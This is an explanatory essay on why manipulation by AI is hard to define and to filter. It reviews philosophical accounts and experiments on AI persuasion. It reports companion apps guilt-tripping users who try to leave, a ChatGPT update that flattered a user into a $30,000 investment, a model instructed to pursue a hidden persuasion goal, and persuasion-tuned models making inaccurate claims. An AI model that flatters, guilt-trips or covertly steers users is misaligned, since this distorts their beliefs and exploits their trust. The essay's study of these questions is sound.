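# Defences against manipulation and distorted belief from advanced AI, and why these harms are hard to define

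## Telling harmful influence from ordinary influence

Advertisers, doctors, teachers, friends and political parties all try to change what others believe or do, and most of this influence is harmless or useful. Conversational AI systems now influence people too, sometimes because a company or campaign has set them up to do so and sometimes as a by-product of being trained to please. Some of that influence will leave people with worse beliefs or less control over their time and money. Researchers, AI companies and legislators want to stop the harmful influence without restricting the rest, but they have trouble telling the two apart. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls manipulation pervasive but poorly understood.

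Telling harmful influence from ordinary influence becomes a practical problem when somebody has to label cases. A chatbot filter has to pass or block a reply, a law has to permit or forbid a sales technique, and a pre-release test has to score a transcript as harmful or harmless. Each label can be wrong in two ways. If a filter passes a harmful message, somebody gets hurt, and if it blocks a harmless one, somebody loses speech or a useful service they had every right to. A stricter filter lets through fewer harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires getting better at telling the cases apart.

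Social media companies have faced this trade-off for years. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and 10–20% of those removals, or hundreds of thousands a day, may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In 2025 Meta loosened its enforcement and began to rely more on users' complaints for less severe violations. Mistakes fell by half, but violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta stressed that most other categories had barely changed. By mid-2026, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were still mistaken, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

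A filter for manipulation would probably do worse. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that an overall accuracy figure mostly reflects the categories with the most removals. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter, which are comparatively easy to recognise, and on fewer than ten million items for violence and incitement. Measuring accuracy also requires a way to check removals. Moderators can check a removed nude photograph against a written rule, but people checking for manipulation disagree about the right answer.

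The rarity of manipulation also raises the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose that one chatbot reply in a thousand is manipulative, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented, and generous to the filter.) In a million replies, the filter catches 950 of the 1,000 manipulative ones. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless replies, which is 19,980, so about 21 of every 22 flags are wrong.

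The wrongly blocked replies also have value. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that measures against manipulation will likely also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), takes error in moderation for granted and asks "which kinds of errors should be preferred". Her question also applies to AI, but answering it requires first being able to recognise an error.

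### The basic terms

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. A neighbour who talks a newcomer into joining the residents' association has persuaded him, whether or not her methods were fair. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject, as when a mechanic shows a customer a worn brake pad and recommends replacing it.

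Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. For example, a dealer might wind back the odometer on a used car. Coercion leaves the target no acceptable alternative, as when a manager threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses to sign a document. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any option. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level.

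Manipulation is especially hard to define. A working definition is influence that works by causing or exploiting a fault in the target's reasoning, feeling or attention, but philosophers dispute the exact wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists ten everyday tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, nagging and guilt trips, but notes that the details matter. For example, making a friend feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation. The entry also points out that if all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion counted as manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, only rational persuasion would be legitimate, which few people would accept.

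Real conversations also mix kinds of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for the benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The paper treats the line between rational persuasion and manipulation as important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice". A filter reading the coach's messages would need a threshold for how much shaming makes them manipulative, given the sound evidence they also contain.

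Epistemic harm is damage to a person's or a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. A man who has read invented health stories for years, and now distrusts his doctor as much as he distrusts quacks, has suffered epistemic harm even if he never falls ill. Harm can also be divided into process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, and outcome harm, the damage that follows. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always causes process harm but only sometimes causes outcome harm.

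Whether influence is manipulative does not settle whether its results are harmful. A daughter who guilt-trips her father into seeing a dentist may improve his dental health. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone uses good reasons to persuade another person to give a child a nutritious meal, but neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Judging influence only by its methods would miss the harm to the child, while judging it only by its results would miss the daughter's manipulation.

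### What AI changes

None of this began with AI, but a human canvasser is paid by the hour, gets tired, knows little about the stranger at the door and talks to one household at a time. A chatbot can hold another conversation at any hour, for as long as the user likes, and each one costs very little. El-Sayed and colleagues single out three other differences: the system can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and humans review only a small fraction of the conversations. Chatbots also have a very large audience. Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. Salesmen have different bad habits, many of which cancel out across thousands of them, whereas a bad habit in one widely used model reaches all its users at once.

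AI systems can change people's minds in experiments, but producing text cheaply is not enough by itself to gain influence. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that evidence of widespread or unusually effective manipulation outside the laboratory is limited. This is a good reason to be less alarmed about mass-produced AI propaganda, but a weaker reason to be less alarmed about chatbots and companion apps, because their users have already chosen to listen.

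### Six test cases

Any proposed line between harmful and harmless influence should sort the following six cases sensibly. None of them depends on a plain lie about facts, because such a lie would make the case too easy to sort.

A soft-drink advert shows friends laughing on a beach, holding bottles of a particular brand. It makes no claims, true or false, and every viewer knows it is an advert. But it also gives no reason to buy the drink. The advertiser hopes viewers will associate the brand with the warmth of the scene. Philosophers have argued over such adverts since at least the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp held that they can be manipulative, while Robert Arrington argued that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone. A rule that prohibited this advert would also prohibit most brand advertising.

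*The anti-smoking advert* is frightening and true. American judges have had to classify something very similar. In 2009 Congress required pictorial warnings on cigarette packs, and the tobacco companies sued. Whether the government could make them print the pictures depended partly on whether the pictures counted as "purely factual". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which chose the first set, had tested among other things whether they left viewers feeling "depressed," "discouraged," or "afraid". The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) struck them down as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion", while granting that none was "patently false".

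Twelve years later, another federal appeals court considered a new set of graphic cigarette warnings. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found the warnings factual and wrote that "emotional response to a statement is irrelevant to its truth". It relied partly on differences between the two sets of images. The older ones included a crying woman and a man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt, while the newer ones were realistic medical illustrations. Still, only the earlier court treated the appeal to emotion as a mark against a true message. The new warnings are not on packs yet. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) reports that the court upheld a postponement of the rule in August 2026, in a decision on the limits of the FDA's powers under the statute.

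*The one-sided adviser* is an AI system instructed to win support for a policy using only true facts. Akbulut and colleagues built something close to it. Their experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in all. In one arm, the model had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive or invent anything. It talked with each participant for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group turned over information cards that the researchers had also slanted. Barristers and campaigners select their facts too, and people don't call a closing speech manipulation, but the jury knows which side the barrister represents. Whether the adviser's user knows about its instructions may determine whether its influence counts as manipulation, so both versions are worth considering.

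In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular AI companions, chatbots sold as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with guilt, a teaser or some other emotional tactic. One example was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". In separate experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment, and the same tactics made them more inclined to drop the app.

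Human friends also say "don't go yet", and people like them for it, so a companion app's protest when a user tries to leave is harder to judge than it looks. De Freitas found in earlier work, mentioned in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. Some of them might well miss the protest if a regulator banned it.

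*The endless feed* is a stream of short videos that a ranking system has tuned for time spent. It fits the definitions worst of all because the feed as a whole contains no argument. Each video may be honest and harmless, and the influence comes from the choice of which one to show next. Bengio and colleagues, writing about chatbot training, describe a gap between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. The feed serves the momentary want very well, but so does a good novel that keeps someone up until two in the morning.

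*The flattering assistant* praises a weak business plan. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT far too flattering. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which the model called a joke product, excrement on a stick, a genius idea and urged its inventor to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after starting the release. Nobody at the company had set out to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company later wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".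 The case is harder to judge if the plan is merely poor, its author is nervous, and a kind human friend would have been encouraging too.

The six cases raise the question of whether a company, court or tester could honestly apply any one principle to all of them and reach verdicts that most people would accept. They also raise the question of which defences would work if no such principle exists. Removing a message requires a verdict on whether it is manipulative. Defences that require much less agreement about what counts as manipulation include attaching missing context to a post, keeping a public record of whose forecasts came true, and giving readers a tool that checks an adviser's claims.

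## What makes persuasion manipulative

A filter can block manipulative replies only if someone first decides what makes a reply manipulative. Philosophers have proposed five main definitions, which they test on example cases. A definition fails if it includes an influence that hardly anyone would call manipulative, or excludes one that nearly everyone would. All five fail on some cases, though not the same ones, and some of these failures matter more for AI systems than for people.

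### Bypassing reason

Perhaps the most natural idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) attribute a similar view to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that a manipulative influence does not adequately engage the target's rational capacities. Sunstein has since doubted that any precise definition will capture the everyday concept. The account fits subliminal advertising best. Flashing "Drink Coke" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice probably doesn't sell Coke, but if it did, it would change what people bought without their weighing anything.

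The problem with this account is deciding how literally to take "bypass". On a strict reading, almost nothing counts as manipulation, because even a woman who gives in to a guilt trip still thinks about her decision. A loose reading includes far too much, because it counts any influence other than reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists graphic pictures of what smoking does, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview as such influences, and none of them looks manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds testimony, since people usually accept what a credible source tells them without consciously weighing it. A defender of the account could count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that a smoker's fear of cancer is rational. But the defender would then have to say which emotions are fitting, which is nearly the question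 the account was supposed to answer.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) raises a different objection to the account, arguing that manipulators can work through the target's reasoning. In Gorin's example, Jones is a US presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture at his public appearances, although he seriously doubts that God exists. Some voters infer that Jones is like them and vote for him. Jones relies on their ability to draw this inference, and would not have quoted Scripture if he thought they couldn't. Yet he still seems to have manipulated them.

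A defender can reply that Jones subverted the voters' reason instead of bypassing it. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert", one of which is producing a state of mind that disrupts reasoning, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. This definition leaves out people who exploit an existing flaw in someone's reasoning. For example, a doctor who does not want to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it. He avoids saying that 90% do, and she turns it down.

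Subverting someone's reason could also mean stopping her from pursuing her own ends effectively. But suppose Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments for atheism, hoping he will kill himself, and Jacques does. He reasoned well, given what he believed. A defender of this definition might reply that Jacques's beliefs about life were mistaken, so he did not do what he really had reason to do.

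To answer that reply, Gorin needs a case in which the target has good reasons and acts on them. He imagines a man who plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told her was true and useful, yet if she later read his diary, she could reasonably complain that he had been manipulating her. This is a better counterexample than Jones, who misleads voters about himself and so arguably subverts their reasoning.

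### Rational manipulation

Few people spend two months setting up a lie. Leaving out an awkward fact is much more common, and honest people do it too. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who supports abortion rights and is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

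1. The persuader is trying to persuade the listener of some claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out, because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey objects to Anna's tactic even if she gave Bob good arguments for a true conclusion. Bob agreed to a discussion, but not to let Anna choose his evidence, and her tactic works only while he doesn't know about it. His new belief is also fragile, because he may drop it and stop trusting Anna if somebody later shows him the missing facts. And if Anna was wrong, she has lost a chance for Bob to correct her.

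Much ordinary advocacy is not manipulative under the fifth condition. Judges tell jurors that the rules keep some kinds of evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman's job is to sell. Breakey also doesn't count it as manipulation when someone with five minutes to speak uses them on her best points. The condition is harder to apply when the listener could reasonably expect either frankness or advocacy, such as when he discusses cars with a best friend who sells them.

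The one-sided adviser from the test cases, an AI system that argues for a policy using only true facts, comes close to meeting all five of Breakey's conditions. If it discloses its instructions, it does not meet the fifth and resembles a barrister. If it keeps them secret, only the second is in doubt, because it is unclear whether an AI system sincerely believes anything. It would be odd to excuse the adviser because it did not believe what it argued. Breakey's account does not require this, since he says that arguments which miss one of his conditions may still be wrong.

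### Hidden influence

Bob has a complaint because he doesn't know what Anna is doing. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) bases its account of manipulation on that kind of ignorance. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering people's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, which leaves them feeling played if they find out afterwards. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision.

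The account fits targeted advertising well. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell from teenagers' posts, pictures and activity when they felt stressed, useless or insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts. An advertiser who used it could reach teenagers at their weakest moments without their knowing why they saw the advert.

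Guilt trips are an obvious problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father, Mike, who wants his daughter Janice to cancel a holiday in Brazil because he thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, feel guilty anyway and cancel. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like Mike are trying to hide their strategy and failing, and hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. That is hard to accept if Janice cancels, because Mike has got what he wanted by making her feel guilty, even though she saw what he was doing.

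Klenk gives the commercial example of a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Customers know what the company is doing, so the influence is not hidden. He also objects that hidden processes shape many ordinary decisions, but this is a stronger objection to the phrase "hidden influence" than to the full definition, which also requires intent and an exploited weakness.

His moral objection is stronger. If manipulation stops once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to notice, which shifts the work of preventing manipulation from the company to its customers. A companion app could print "this app wants you to keep talking" above every reply. On the hidden-influence account, this notice might end the manipulation even if lonely users found it just as hard to leave.

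### Trickery

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) restates his definition of manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state". The state can be a belief, a desire, an emotion or a pattern of attention. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. On this account, the model manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy until Othello kills his wife.

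The account also handles emotional appeals better than the other accounts do, because it separates cases that look alike. Barnhill contrasts Mike's guilt trip with a father making his daughter feel guilty about embezzling from her employer. Guilt is appropriate for the embezzler but not for the holidaymaker. She also compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing with a baker who leaves a tray of them by an open window. A pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house. By the same reasoning, a frightening anti-smoking advert is not manipulative as long as the fear matches the danger.

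Barnhill herself accepts a narrower version, which counts only influence that makes people fall short in ways that are usually bad for them, or likely to be bad for them in the circumstances. This excludes cases like an adviser telling a president that harsh policies will get him re-elected. The adviser may be encouraging excessive self-interest, but Barnhill regards this as advice rather than manipulation.

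Philosophers disagree about whose standards should determine whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle's original account uses the influencer's own standards, so a man who sincerely believes that vaccines contain tracking chips, and terrifies his neighbours by telling them this, is not manipulating them. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, but a company that used those in a filter would have to decide how frightened people ought to be of vaccines, immigrants or AI. Noggle also points out that the influencer's standards are hard to apply when dozens of people work on one campaign advert, because they may disagree about whether its reasons are good.

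Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also fit the account poorly. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola has no false belief about the food or about Mark, and if he means the threat, her fear is reasonable.

### Pressure

The pressure account easily fits the case of Carola's lunch. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably expect the target to refuse. An early version by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

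But Iago puts no pressure on Othello, so not all manipulation involves pressure. Most supporters of the account claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. Even that claim may be too strong. Barnhill imagines two strangers who grab the same $10 coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!", and the other, who doesn't really expect violence, lets go. She thinks this is intimidation, not manipulation.

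Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but does not explain why the two belong together. In recent work, also described in the encyclopedia, Noggle has tried to unite them by arguing that both cause mistakes. The tricked person forms a faulty mental state, while the pressured person gives in against their better judgement. This account fits some teenagers who start smoking because their friends do, but it fits less well when a father buys a nagging child an ice cream, because he may be right that twenty minutes of peace is worth an ice cream.

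### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by what the manipulator fails to care about, whereas the earlier accounts define it by what the manipulator does to the target. On his account, influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the choice of method is not explained by a wish to show the target reasons. Showing reasons means helping people to recognise the reasons they actually have and act on them, and a picture or a display of emotion can do that as well as an argument. The manipulator uses whatever works, and need not want anyone to make a mistake.

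In Klenk's more exact version, an influencer is manipulating unless he meets two conditions: he would have chosen a different method if his had not shown the target reasons, and any method he chose would have shown the target reasons. Jones fails because he would have quoted baseball scores if those had won over religious conservatives. Klenk adds the second condition to deal with an imaginary Mr Spock, whom people can influence only with written proofs. Every available method shows Spock reasons, so even a cynic meets the first condition. But the cynic seems to meet the second too, so the informal definition probably works better.

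Of these accounts, only carelessness explains the sceptical politician, the guilt trip, the nagging child and Iago with one idea. But it also counts many harmless things as manipulation. Parents distract toddlers, and people flirt to get a date, without caring whether they reveal any reasons. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers often manipulate, and says that they may do nothing wrong. An honest salesman who lists a car's real advantages only because they help sell it would also be a manipulator, as would most barristers.

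Carelessness is also hard to detect. Two companies could print the same poster about a new medicine, one because the poster explains the benefits and the other because the poster did best in tests. Only the second company would be manipulating people. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He doubts that a text classifier could tell which without knowing how the sentence came about. If he is right, manipulation will be hard to catch by scanning chatbot transcripts.

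### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Trickery and hidden influence both require someone who means to mislead or to act covertly. This usually seems right for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted by Jongepier and Klenk, points out how strange it would be to apologise for manipulating someone and add "I didn't mean to". But even some human cases are less clear. In an example by Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, and the gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends that.

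Software makes the problem much harder. Many websites use A/B testing, showing different versions of a page to different visitors and comparing the results. Klenk notes that some tools then publish the winning version automatically. That version could trick people into buying insurance without the site's owner wanting to trick anyone or even looking at the page.

According to Klenk, most people think that AI systems have no intentions, although recent advances have reopened the debate. If they have none and manipulation requires them, a companion app that begs its user to stay isn't manipulating him, whatever effect it has. But under a definition that ignores intentions and aims altogether, a very tall man would be manipulating every stranger who finds him intimidating.

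One option is to look for the intention in the company that deploys the system. This works well if a campaign instructs a chatbot to mislead voters, but not for OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, which involved no plan to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a weaker requirement, under which a system is manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. But then the same guilt trip would be manipulative coming from a careless company's app and not from a careful company's, even though the user would notice no difference.

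Another approach is to ask what the system's training rewarded, which engineers can often answer without guessing at anyone's state of mind. If training rewarded a shopping assistant for completed sales, that is a good reason to suspect its sales talk, but not proof, because honest comparisons may have earned it more sales in training. A harmless-sounding objective can also produce manipulative behaviour, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings probably did. Testers therefore still have to judge whether the behaviour itself is manipulative.

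Klenk offers his own account as the solution. It doesn't require intentions if one asks what function each output serves. A "watch next video" button counts as manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, not to show them reasons. But most commercial design counts as manipulative under this test, including buttons that viewers find convenient, so a company that applied it would learn very little about what to remove. A button's function also presumably comes from what its designers wanted or what testing selected, so this solution partly depends on the other two.

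In early 2024, Klenk treated chatbots tuned to influence their users as a future possibility. A year later, the flattering update showed how easily a company can produce something close to one by accident. A court deciding who should pay will probably give the most weight to the company's intentions and the care it took. Researchers comparing two models can use a working definition, as Google DeepMind's researchers did, and look at what each model does.

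### The test cases under the five accounts

The table applies the five accounts to the first four test cases, including both the secret and disclosed versions of the one-sided adviser. It uses the loose reading of "bypassing reason" because almost nothing would count as manipulative under the strict one. It also assumes that the companion app's makers kept its emotional farewells because these messages hold users' attention.

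| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Trickery | Pressure | Careless about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-drink advert | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Anti-smoking advert | Yes | No | No | No | Depends |
| Adviser with secret instructions | No | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Adviser with disclosed instructions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Companion app's plea to stay | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

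It is unclear whether the soft-drink advert is manipulative. Viewers know they are watching an advert, but may not notice that they are coming to associate the brand with the warmth of the beach. It is also debatable whether wanting a drink for its image is more like buying a house for its smell or a cookie for its smell.

The anti-smoking advert frightens people openly and with good reason. Whether it is careless depends on why its makers chose the picture. The FDA checked whether its first warnings frightened viewers. On this account, that check would suggest carelessness if the agency had been willing to use any picture that reduced smoking, but not if it wanted to know whether people had grasped the danger.

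Users can see the companion app's plea, but they may not see the commercial purpose behind it. The plea counts as trickery only if someone intended users to feel guilty about closing the app and believed that guilt was misplaced.

The accounts disagree about every case. In the two versions of the adviser case, disclosure changes whether the adviser counts as manipulative under the hidden influence and trickery accounts, but not under the carelessness account. Most people would think disclosure makes a large difference, which counts against using carelessness alone.

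Combining the accounts does not help. If a case must meet all five accounts, none counts as manipulative, but if meeting one is enough, every case does, including the anti-smoking advert and an adviser that behaves like a barrister. Klenk mentions a 2021 paper on language agents by Kenton and colleagues, who counted any influence that bypassed reason, tricked people or pressured them, and admitted that their definition might be "too wide-ranging".

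Going by a simple majority of the five accounts works surprisingly well. The secret adviser and the companion app are manipulative under three of them, the anti-smoking advert under at most two, and the disclosed adviser under only one. The soft-drink advert remains undecided, as it has been among philosophers for forty years. But the accounts overlap, and nobody has given a reason to weight them equally, so the majority is at best a rough guide to which cases deserve a closer look.

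### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Deciding that an influence is manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, partly for a reason that Jongepier and Klenk take from Allen Wood. People often explain what is wrong with a social media platform by calling it manipulative. If "manipulative" already meant "wrong", this would explain almost nothing.

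Hardly any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a man who manipulates a friend into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. The man probably does the right thing, but an honest way of doing it would have been better. This suggests that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

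Others think that manipulation sometimes needs no excuse, as when a footballer feints left before running right. Gorin would add the case of a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient can make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. Shlomo Cohen goes furthest and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, but he uses the word broadly enough to include the small tactics people use to put each other at ease.

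Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that, when it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right. If she is correct, a regulator would not need to define manipulation and could instead ask which right a companion app infringes when it begs a user to stay. But the regulator would need a reason to believe in that right other than that the manipulation seems wrong, and some clear cases of wrongful manipulation may not infringe any such right.

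Even with a reliable manipulation detector, an AI company would still have to decide what to block. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating customers, and may be justified in doing so. A health chatbot could use similar tactics to get people to take their medicine. The broader the definition of manipulation, the more of these cases the company has to decide. Klenk puts the parent, the lover and the companion app in the same category. Klenk then has to separate them by asking whether people in that setting owe each other reasons, but there is no agreement yet on what a companion app owes its users.

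## How AI changes minds in experiments and in elections

Most definitions of manipulation depend on how someone is influenced, so it matters how AI systems change people's minds. In the usual experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats with an AI system instructed to push them one way, and rates the statement again. Other participants chat about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

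### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added human persuaders to this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether a person or a machine was writing. In three of the four experiments, the conversations were about British policy proposals and typically lasted about 15 minutes.

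The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and the typical one had already held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

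| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted people's views by about 13 percentage points. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 debaters and members of the public was, and none scored above the AI average.

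For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made far more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, give or take about 1.7. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage over coached champions therefore came from writing more. The experimental platform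 blocked pasting, so human persuaders who could paste prepared answers might close some of the gap.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that sums below a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. People probably do give away a small windfall more readily than £50 of their own salary.

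Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### The number of facts and their accuracy

An earlier and larger project suggested that AI persuades by supplying many facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive.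 Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving a model the participant's views, age, gender and politics added 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. However, these models had only questionnaire answers to work from, and an assistant with access to years of someone's messages might be more persuasive.

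Training a model to persuade had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 percentage points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest AI companies therefore won't stop a determined group from building a persuasive chatbot.

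In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

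The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. False claims also had no detectable extra effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may simply run out of good ones. The loss of accuracy varied widely. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies reduced the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Persuasive AI can therefore be accurate, but a developer who rewards only persuasion shouldn't expect it to be.

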